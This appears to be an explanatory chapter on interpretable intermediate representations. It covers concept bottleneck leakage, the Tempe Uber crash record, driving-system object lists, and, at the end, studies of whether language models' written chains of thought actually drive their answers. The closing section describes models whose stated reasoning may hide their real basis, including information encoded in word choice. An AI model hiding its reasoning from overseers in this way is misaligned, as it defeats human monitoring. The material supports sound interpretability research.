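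*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple method for building a concept layer. The researchers took an image classifier, resized one of its layers to have one number per concept, and added a training penalty for wrong concept predictions. Others had used similar designs in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues tested whether this accuracy gap remained with modern networks.

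### Training the two stages

In the notation used for the shop's assistant, the analysis stage *f* predicts the concepts from an image *x*, and the generation stage *g* predicts the answer from the concepts. Each training image comes with the right answer *y* and with concept labels *c* that people supplied. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise this sum over all the images:

Σ [ *L*ʸ(*g*(*f*(*x*)), *y*) + λ *L*ᶜ(*f*(*x*), *c*) ]

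*L*ʸ measures the error in the answer and *L*ᶜ the total error in the concepts. The number λ sets how heavily concept errors count. When λ is close to zero, this becomes end-to-end training.

Developers can also train the stages in two other ways. In sequential training, they train *f* on the concept labels, freeze it, and then train *g* on *f*'s predictions, so *g* can adapt to *f*'s mistakes. In independent training, *g* learns from the human concept labels and receives predictions from *f* only once the system is in use.

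Koh and colleagues compared all three on two collections of images. One had 36,369 knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical error but give extra weight to large mistakes.

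| Training | Knee X-rays, error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end, without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the images to match the end-to-end network. The ten concepts are features radiologists use when they grade arthritis, so it isn't surprising that they are enough. On the bird images, using concepts reduced accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

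This comparison leaves out the labeling work, which required someone to judge ten features on every X-ray. Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra work may be small if a doctor is already examining the image.

Using concepts reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint model 48%. Many species have black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the joint model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

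### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist who sees that a bone spur the model predicted is really a flaw in the image can change the predicted value and have the model grade the knee again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the values in the records. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in knee grading from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved the bird results, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours.

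The independent model did best when all ten knee concepts were corrected, because its generation stage had learned from true values. A joint model with a very low λ did slightly worse after correction than before. Its generation stage had apparently learned to use the predicted values in a way their labels didn't describe, so correcting the values removed information it relied on.

To remove noise from the bird labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same ones, so if most crows in the collection had black wings, they labelled all crows that way. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some photographs therefore have labels for features that aren't visible, for example because the bird is facing away. Nobody can check "striped breast" against a photograph of a bird's back the way a clerk could check the date in the kettle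 record against the customer's message. Training on these labels also rewards a network for recognising the species first and then listing its usual features, which is the reverse of the intended order.

### Finding leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the knee models by removing nine of the ten concepts. If the remaining number contained only its own concept, the model should have become much less accurate. They compared each one-concept model with a predictor given the true value of the same concept.

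The true values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than their 0.42 with all ten concepts. A number labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have contained a lot of other information about the knee.

Margeloiu and colleagues' results suggest that sequential training does not avoid the problem. They thought it did, since *f* learns its concepts without reference to the final grade, but the sequential model beat the true concept in nine of the ten cases, usually by a small margin, and tied in the other.

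Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how this can happen in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from the training and test images of handwritten digits, then sequentially trained a model to tell whether a digit was odd or even using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The right value of both concepts was always "no", so a predictor that used the true concepts could only guess and would be right half the time, but the model was right 69% of the time.

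This happens because the model passed on a score for each concept, not a yes or no. The correct value was the same for every image, but the scores still varied. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores roughly followed the main way in which the images differed, and that this difference alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The generation stage can therefore learn which scores go with odd digits, even though nobody trained the analysis stage to send this information.

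Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the model received data based on three random numbers and had to predict whether at least two were positive, but its concepts covered the signs of only two of them. Knowing those two signs allows an accuracy of 75% at best, because they differ half the time, and the answer then depends on the missing sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time. (The paper gives the limit as about 83%, which seems to be an error, but the model exceeded that too.) Its two scores still tracked their own concepts closely, so checking the concepts would not have revealed the leakage.

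### How much the scores can hold

A yes-or-no concept can carry at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The 112 bird concepts can therefore carry at most 112 bits. If the analysis stage passes on each concept as a score from 0.00 to 1.00, the score has 101 possible values and can carry log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. The same concepts can then carry

112 × log₂ 101 ≈ 746 bits

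Networks compute with more than two decimal places, so their real limit is higher still.

Identifying one of 200 species takes only log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Suppose an auditor counts any score from 0.51 to 1.00 as "yes", and a bird has both a black wing and a short beak. The two scores can take 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of values without changing either "yes", which is enough to give each species its own pair, such as 0.63 and 0.88. Every concept would be correct, and the generation stage could still identify the species from the decimals.

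A real network is unlikely to use such a tidy code, and these figures are limits rather than measurements. But they show why high concept accuracy is weak evidence that the answer depends on the concepts.

Even 112 bits is far more than 7.6, so yes-or-no concepts could also carry a hidden code. But the network would generally have to get some of these concepts wrong to send it, and a human auditor could find those errors by looking at the bird.

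### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, but this usually reduces accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez explain why in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). For example, if a classifier's only concepts are "fur" and "tail", yes or no answers can't distinguish cats from dogs. A model that passes on scores can, by giving cats a slightly higher score for fur and dogs a slightly higher score for tail.

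Mahinpei and colleagues measured the difference between yes-or-no values and scores using concepts that had no meaning. They divided images of four digits along random boundaries and trained models to predict which side of each boundary an image fell on. A model given yes-or-no values for 100 of these concepts distinguished odd from even digits 78% of the time, compared with 92% for a model given scores. The meaningless concepts were still useful because enough yes-or-no answers about an image narrow down what it shows. Good accuracy from a concept layer is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are the right ones.

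Havasi and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by predicting the concepts one after another, so that a "yes" for fur can make scales less likely. They also add a side channel, a small set of unlabelled yes-or-no values that the model learns and the generation stage can use for whatever the labelled concepts omit. They report that the modified models match the accuracy of leaking models and predict concepts much more accurately.

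A side channel is a bypass, though at least a declared one. Its developers can measure how much the model needs it. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score,

completeness = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. A score of 1 means that the labelled concepts contain everything in the image that helps to predict the answer. Users can also turn the side channel off at the cost of some accuracy. The model then estimates the unlabelled values from the labelled ones and no longer takes them from the image.

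A side channel makes correcting concepts less reliable, as Koh and colleagues warned, because the unlabelled values may include their own version of the concept the user has just changed. The shop had the same problem when it sent the customer's message along with the record. An unlabelled value also doesn't necessarily capture the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added such a value to their model with the missing sign, the value didn't reliably represent that sign, and it sometimes contained information about the other two.

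*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes penalising a model during training for relying on its side channel. This lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

Some designs make leakage worse. A concept embedding model gives each concept a whole vector instead of a single score, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for unlabelled information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such a model may be harder to interpret than the original concept bottleneck model.

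### Measuring what the labels omit

Recent measures of leakage mostly follow the logic of the one-concept test. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as occurring when a predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does:

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*)

Here *ĉ* is the prediction and *c* is the truth. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns a similar idea into a practical test. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and compares how well they predict the answer as the number of concepts grows. If the classifier trained on the predicted concepts does better, the difference counts as leakage. In one of the paper's examples, a model identifies men in photographs by encoding the name of a basketball team in the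 concept "young".

The result still depends on the choice of classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that some classifiers gave much steadier measurements than others, though they tested their method mainly on artificial data. As Quigley and Maynard would put it, the classifier is part of the measuring instrument. If it is too simple to detect the hidden information, the measurement may wrongly show that there is none.

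A low leakage score can also be misleading when a model's answer doesn't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each once. Task leakage was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.10 for a concept embedding model and 0.11 for a design that represents uncertainty about each concept. The fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An auditor should therefore check for such a bypass before using the score.

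### Modules and concepts with unintended meanings

A name can be wrong even when the decimals hide no extra information. Neural module networks answer a question with a chain of small networks, each named for its job, so the chain looks like a readable plan of the reasoning. For "Are all the dogs black?", a "find" module should mark the dogs in the picture, and a "filter" module should keep the black ones.

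In 2020, Sanjay Subramanian and colleagues checked what the modules produced, using statements about pairs of photographs and questions about passages of text. When the networks had learned only from final answers, the intermediate results often didn't match the modules' names. This can happen because end-to-end training rewards only the answer. If "find" marks just the black dogs and a later module compensates, the answer is still right, so training doesn't correct either module. When the researchers also trained the modules on correct intermediate results and restricted what each could compute, the results matched the names much more closely, with little loss of accuracy.

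Emanuele Marconato and colleagues studied a related problem in 2023, which they call a reasoning shortcut. It affects systems that learn concepts from images and then apply fixed logical rules to them. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the system learns only from examples of when to stop. It could learn to report every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian:

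| In front of the car | Concept reported | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go |

Every decision is right, so more examples of the same kind would not correct the swap. The swap becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. For example, an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency, but must still stop for people, would drive at a pedestrian.

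The swap is an error entirely in the analysis stage, and the simplest way to find it is to compare the reported concepts with the scene. The remedies for leakage don't apply, because the system has no bypass and its concepts can be strictly yes or no. Changing a concept by hand would not expose the swap either. If a tester sets "pedestrian" to yes, the car stops, as the label implies it should. Training on concept labels prevents a straightforward swap like this one, which is a good reason to pay for labels even when the final answers are already accurate.

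### Concept layers in language models

People can list the features of a knee X-ray, but a language model may need to write about anything. A concept layer for a language model therefore requires far more concepts and labeled examples, too many for developers to find and label by hand.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) automates the labelling. For a task such as sorting news stories by subject, a chatbot proposes concepts for each subject. A separate model then converts the concepts and stories into vectors and scores each concept-story pair by similarity. The method doesn't need to query a language model about every text, so it can handle collections of more than 500,000 texts. An earlier design, the text bottleneck model, had GPT-4 label the concepts.

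The version that classifies text bases its whole prediction on the concept scores, and its accuracy is close to that of ordinary networks trained for the same task. However, the labelling method also uses each text's correct subject. If a story is about sport, the method sets the scores for concepts belonging to other subjects to zero. This corrects many errors, but it creates the same problem as labelling birds by species. A sports story about a stadium's finances may contain a business concept that the method labels as absent, and the network learns to predict the subject along with the concepts.

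Generating text requires much more information than classifying it, so the version that generates text has a side channel of unlabelled numbers beside its concepts. Training discourages the side channel from carrying information already in the concepts.

The American company Guide Labs applied the idea on a larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which it released in February 2026. The company describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace each token, or piece of a word, to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to the model's training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026).

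Guide Labs needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens. According to its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's labelling system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. The company then trained a program to apply these concepts to passages of text. A label may therefore fit a passage without fitting every word in it. For example, a passage about tenancy law contains many words, such as "the" and "month", that have little to do with tenancy.

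The concept layer comes just before the final step that chooses a token. For each possible next token, the model adds up a score:

score = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The discovered concepts are about 100,000 more directions that the model learned without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the score is a sum, a user can see exactly how much each part contributed, and removing a concept removes its contribution to that score.

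Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the case when it says this design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Only about a quarter of the concepts had labels during training, and a prediction can also use the residual. The share that passes through the labelled concepts varies from one token to the next. Guide Labs reports that as its models get larger, more of the prediction goes through concepts rather than the residual. But a prediction that relied entirely on discovered concepts would apparently count as a success by this measure, even though nobody had said in advance what those concepts meant.

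Some of the discovered concepts seem to have clear meanings. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. People supplied these interpretations after training, and a few good examples don't show how many of the 100,000 concepts can be interpreted this way. The residual, which the company's software page describes as a small correction, can still determine the next word when two candidates have nearly equal scores.

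Guide Labs says that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in their data and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. In a better test, the company compared smaller models trained with and without the layer and found a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. Outsiders would find this test hard to repeat because the public release does not include the training code.

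The company also claims that the concepts are useful for controlling the model. Its chief executive, Adebayo, reports in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026) that suppressing the relevant concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than retraining on 10,000 labelled examples. If this is right, those concepts influence the output roughly as their labels imply. The model may also produce harmful text through concepts that nobody suppressed, which could explain the remaining 29%.

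An online forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The sum partly answers this objection, because every concept's contribution goes into the score, but it doesn't show that the number labelled "tenancy law" contains only tenancy law. Margeloiu and colleagues asked that question about the knees, and a similar test of Steerling would be valuable. The published results on Steerling so far appear to come from Guide Labs.

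Even without leakage, a list of active concepts records less of a text's meaning than a meaning graph does. "The landlord owes the tenant £500" and "The tenant owes the landlord £500" involve the same concepts. If Steerling wrote the wrong one, its concept layer might correctly show that tenancy and debt contributed to the sentence, but an auditor still wouldn't know why the model reversed the two people. The mistake would probably have occurred before the concept layer, because most of the network's computation takes place there.

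## The object list in driving systems

The object list in a self-driving car is more specific than a list of active concepts because it records a label, position and movement for each thing on the road. An entry might read "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, 2 metres left of the lane, walking right at 1.4 metres per second", and anyone at the roadside could judge whether it was true.

In the classic design, a perception stage uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to build the object list and record road elements such as lanes and traffic lights. A prediction stage estimates where each object will go, and a planning stage chooses the car's path and speed. Perception is the analysis stage, and prediction and planning form the generation stage.

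### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table, condensed from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go.

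| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
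| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of driving along it. The woman was walking across the road from left to right, but whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

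At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of

*v*² / 2*d* = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

The software's braking limit was 7 m/s². In such an emergency it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. After the delay, the rules allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision altogether. The car therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit her at 39 mph.

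### Faults that the record exposed

Perception failed because it never labelled her a pedestrian. Prediction also failed, because it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her crossing the road. Someone following Ng's procedure of correcting the first component's output might have blamed perception alone, because with a steady "pedestrian" label the software would have kept her history and might have predicted that she would cross. But the rule that discarded histories would have remained, and it could have caused a similar failure with another object that was hard to classify.

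The NTSB could name other design faults. The software did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It suppressed emergency braking, and it would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, but Uber had not corrected the faults.

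The record doesn't show why the perception stage kept changing the label. At one point the report attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them a goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk, which explains a wrong prediction but not a wrong label.

The object list also could not show everything that contributed to the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations of the pedestrian's movement.

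Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. But it also labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her history would have been enough to prevent the crash.

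### Waymo's list beside the main channel

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved away from an object list as the main connection between stages. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a system with three large parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A world decoder uses the results to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

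The parts of Waymo's driving system are connected mainly by learned vectors, and Waymo trains the whole system end-to-end. The system also outputs objects, semantic attributes and road elements in readable form. Waymo uses these outputs to validate the car's decisions while it drives, to run realistic simulations, and to provide feedback for evaluation and training.

In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explains the preference for vectors by arguing that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. A pedestrian's posture may matter even if the list has no field for it. EMMA, a research model that Waymo presented in 2024, yielded to a dog on the road although Waymo had not trained it to detect dogs. A planner that received only EMMA's labelled objects might have received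 no information about the dog.

Developers can train readable outputs alongside a planner by adding the errors of both. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the formula for an earlier Uber design:

*L* = *L*(perception) + β *L*(planning)

Here *L* is the total error that training reduces, and β sets how heavily planning errors count. The formula resembles the one for joint training of a concept bottleneck model, but a bottleneck model has to compute its answer from the concepts. Without that restriction, training rewards a good object list and a good plan but does not require the plan to depend on the list.

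A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the sensor fusion encoder passing both objects and vectors to the decoder. The object list may therefore influence the plan, but it is not the only channel. The vectors bypass the list, much as the unlabelled remainder in Steerling's concept layer bypasses the labelled concepts, and Waymo openly acknowledges them.

Engineers can still audit perception by comparing the list with the scene and finding errors such as a missing cyclist. But if the list includes the cyclist and the car drives safely past, they don't know whether the planner used that entry. If the Tempe car had worked this way, investigators could have found the same wrong labels, but they couldn't have concluded that the labels caused the wrong plan.

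### Checking the path before the car follows it

Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks the paths their machine-learning model produces. Waymo gives little detail about these checks, but in principle the layer could reject a path that runs through a listed object, leaves the road or crosses a junction against a red light. It could do this even if the planner had ignored the object list, because it examines the path and not how the planner chose it.

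A readable object list is useful for checking a proposed path, even when the planner also receives vectors. Engineers can test the checker by giving it a list and a path and seeing whether its verdict is correct. But the checker can't detect a collision with an object missing from the list. If the list and the planner's vectors come from the same encoder, one perception error could also affect both the planner and the checker. In the Tempe crash, a checker that relied on the software's predictions would have detected no conflict until the woman was already entering the car's lane.

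A backup safety system can also hide a planner's mistakes from anyone who sees only how the car behaves. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes tests by the driving company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a car correctly detected a cyclist and stopped. A display showed that the experimental planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and later analysis showed that a separate safety system had braked the car.

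The display came from CW-Net, a network that explains a planner's decisions using concepts such as "close to cyclist". In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, even after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) reports that the explanations helped the person behind the wheel predict what the car would do.

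According to Tomov, the planner acts only on these concepts, and adding them changed driving performance by less than 1%. If the planner does act only on them, CW-Net's concepts come closer to being its sole input than Waymo's object list does. CW-Net could still have the leakage found in other concept layers. The two incidents are also the developers' own examples.

### The case for a single network

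Tesla used to have a modular driving system. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, acknowledged in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), that the modular system was "so much easier to debug". Tesla still replaced it with one large network, trained end-to-end, that turns camera images and other sensor data into driving actions.

His first reason was that human preferences are hard to write as rules. For example, a driver may briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. To write a rule for this, engineers would have to weigh driving through the puddle against the risk of crossing the centre line. A network can learn this trade-off from human drivers.

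The puddle example is a good argument against hand-written planning rules but a weaker one against an object list, because a learned planner could receive a list that included the puddle and learn from people when to go around it.

Elluswamy's stronger argument is that the connection between perception and planning loses information, including how uncertain perception is. The Tempe crash partly supports him. The software alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but at each moment the next stage treated a single label as certain. An object list could include a probability for each label, although Elluswamy argues that it is difficult to carry this uncertainty through the whole system.

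Tesla's network can also output objects, road boundaries and a three-dimensional map of occupied space, which engineers use for debugging. Elluswamy says that only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary. A correct map of an obstacle therefore does not prove that the car will brake for it. Tesla also reruns old failures in a simulator with newer networks, which can show that the driving has improved but not which part of the network was at fault.

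Wayve, a British company, similarly argues that one network adapts more easily to new cities than a collection of hand-engineered parts. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts the description "sensor inputs, motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle" in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, partly because developers must be able to validate the system. Waymo's and Wayve's designs may be less different than the companies suggest. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which the company has not explained in detail. Like Wayve, Waymo trains its system end-to-end.

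### Driving with and without object labels

Results from smaller systems are mixed. *PRIX* (2025) trained a camera-only planner and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic. The planner scored 70.4 when trained on planning alone. Adding training tasks such as detecting objects and labelling image regions raised the score.

*GGDriver* (2026) reports that a planner trained without object labels can match or outperform planners that use them on the same benchmark. This planner summarises each camera's view in 16 learned vectors. The paper argues that labels are expensive and limit a system to what annotators chose to mark.

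*GGDriver*'s own method makes the stages harder to separate. The planner first produces a rough route and then processes the parts of the image along it again. An auditor can't check a finished description of the scene before planning begins, because the visual information the planner uses depends partly on its plan.

*MAP* (2025) switched off the outputs of the perception modules in an existing planner and found that its plans became only slightly worse. However, *MAP*'s own simpler design had a relatively high collision rate, which the paper tentatively attributes to removing the modules for tracking other vehicles and predicting their motion. Average error can hide a loss that matters mainly in dangerous situations.

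A system with more accurate readable outputs doesn't necessarily plan better either. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) compared a full training method with versions that lacked one component. The full method produced the most accurate plans and the fewest collisions, but the reduced versions scored higher on some measures of mapping or predicting other vehicles' movements.

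### Testing whether the plan depends on an object

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tested a planner called SparseDrive, which has a separate vector for each object it detects. They removed one object's vector at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. They then compared this movement with a score for whether the object could physically affect the car:

relevance = *c* × max(π, τ) × ω

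Here *c* is the detection confidence, π measures overlap with the car's path, τ measures how soon a collision could happen, and ω depends on the kind of object. An object with low relevance should have little effect on the plan.

On average, relevant objects changed the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In some scenes, though, an irrelevant object changed it as much as a hazard did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard accuracy measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the problem.

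The relevance score can be too strict. A child standing still on the pavement has no overlap with the car's path and no predicted collision, so π and τ are zero and the child's relevance is zero whatever the value of ω, even though a careful driver might slow down. The score also depends on the perception stage's own detections, so a hazard that perception missed gets no score.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found the opposite failure, a planner that responded too little to something it had detected. They gave NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle. A simple decoder used the model's visual vectors to identify which scenes contained the obstacle, scoring 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths went through the obstacle.

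The model relied much more on the car's recent speed than on its cameras. In a separate test on recorded drives, removing the speed history changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Letting the model update its plan as it approached an obstacle did not solve the problem. In 24 simulated scenes where it had to brake for a stopped car, it slowed down but still hit the car in 13.

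Cercola and colleagues then fed the obstacle's exact position into the process that generates the path, without retraining the model. The share of paths that went through the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The model could therefore plan to brake, but its visual information had too little influence on the plan. At new sites, a position estimated from the model's own vectors reduced the share from 65.0% to 11.7%.

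These were deliberately difficult scenes for a single model. On ordinary recorded drives past stationary objects, where the car did not need to brake, only 2.5% of its paths entered an object's space. But someone who audited only the decoder's output would have concluded that the model detected obstacles almost perfectly and missed the danger.

Developers are trying to strengthen the connection between perception and planning during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) uses detected objects and lanes as feedback for the planner. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) adds a branch that plans from the scene and relies less on the car's own speed and motion. Adding a training step that improved this branch's view of the scene reduced collisions by more than 60%.

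### What regulators have asked to see

When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, had no mandatory standard for automated driving systems. Its voluntary guidance listed 12 safety elements, including data recording and object detection and response, but gave no method for judging whether a company's approach was adequate. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments, which the agency would then evaluate. It also asked Arizona to require an application before allowing tests.

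In 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports can help identify a dangerous system, but the reporting requirement doesn't make a company show before a crash that its planner responds to what its perception stage detects. Regulators could ask for paired tests like those of Cercola and colleagues, in which the company runs the same scene with and without an obstacle and shows that the car changes its plan in time.

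## Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is attractive as an intermediate representation because it consists of discrete symbols in a language people already read, can cover any subject, and does not require anyone to draw graphs or label concepts. But the answer may not depend on it, much as a car's planner may not use an object list. A language model can still use the original question when it writes its answer, whereas a solver receives only the formulas.

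Suppose the shop replaces its two-stage assistant with a single language model. Given the message about the kettle, the model writes, "2/3 means 2 March, which was 12 days ago. The limit is 30 days, so I should accept the return." It then writes the reply. A clerk can check the date, the number of days and the limit, but not whether these facts are the reason for the model's decision, as the word "so" implies. The model might accept returns from every polite customer, whatever the date.

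### How an answer can bypass the text

The model writes its reasoning *z* from the question *x*, and then writes the answer *y* from both:

*z* ~ *P*(*z* | *x*),  *y* ~ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Nothing in the design of an ordinary language model makes the text the sole channel.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the network can also use the activations it computed for earlier tokens. The question and the text completely determine these activations, so they add no new facts, but they can encode a conclusion that never appears in the text. For example, the activations computed from the customer's message might already encode a decision to give a refund, and that decision could affect the reply without passing through the sentence about 2 March.

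### Cutting, altering and rewording the reasoning

One obvious way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they had a second model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, then let the first model continue from there.

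One question described an imaginary people, 30% of whom own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model got 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer clearly depended on the model's written reasoning.

That was not true of every task. The table's scores for cutting and for mistakes are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

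| Task | Cutting the text | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions the reasoning made almost no difference, probably because the model could already answer them. On the logic questions, changing the text often changed the answer, but having the text raised accuracy by only one point, so a model can depend on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

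Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests for reasoning that the words did not express. A model might encode information in its choice of words, a form of leakage like the extra decimals in a concept score, so they had a model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed. A model might also benefit from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text contains. When they tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve.

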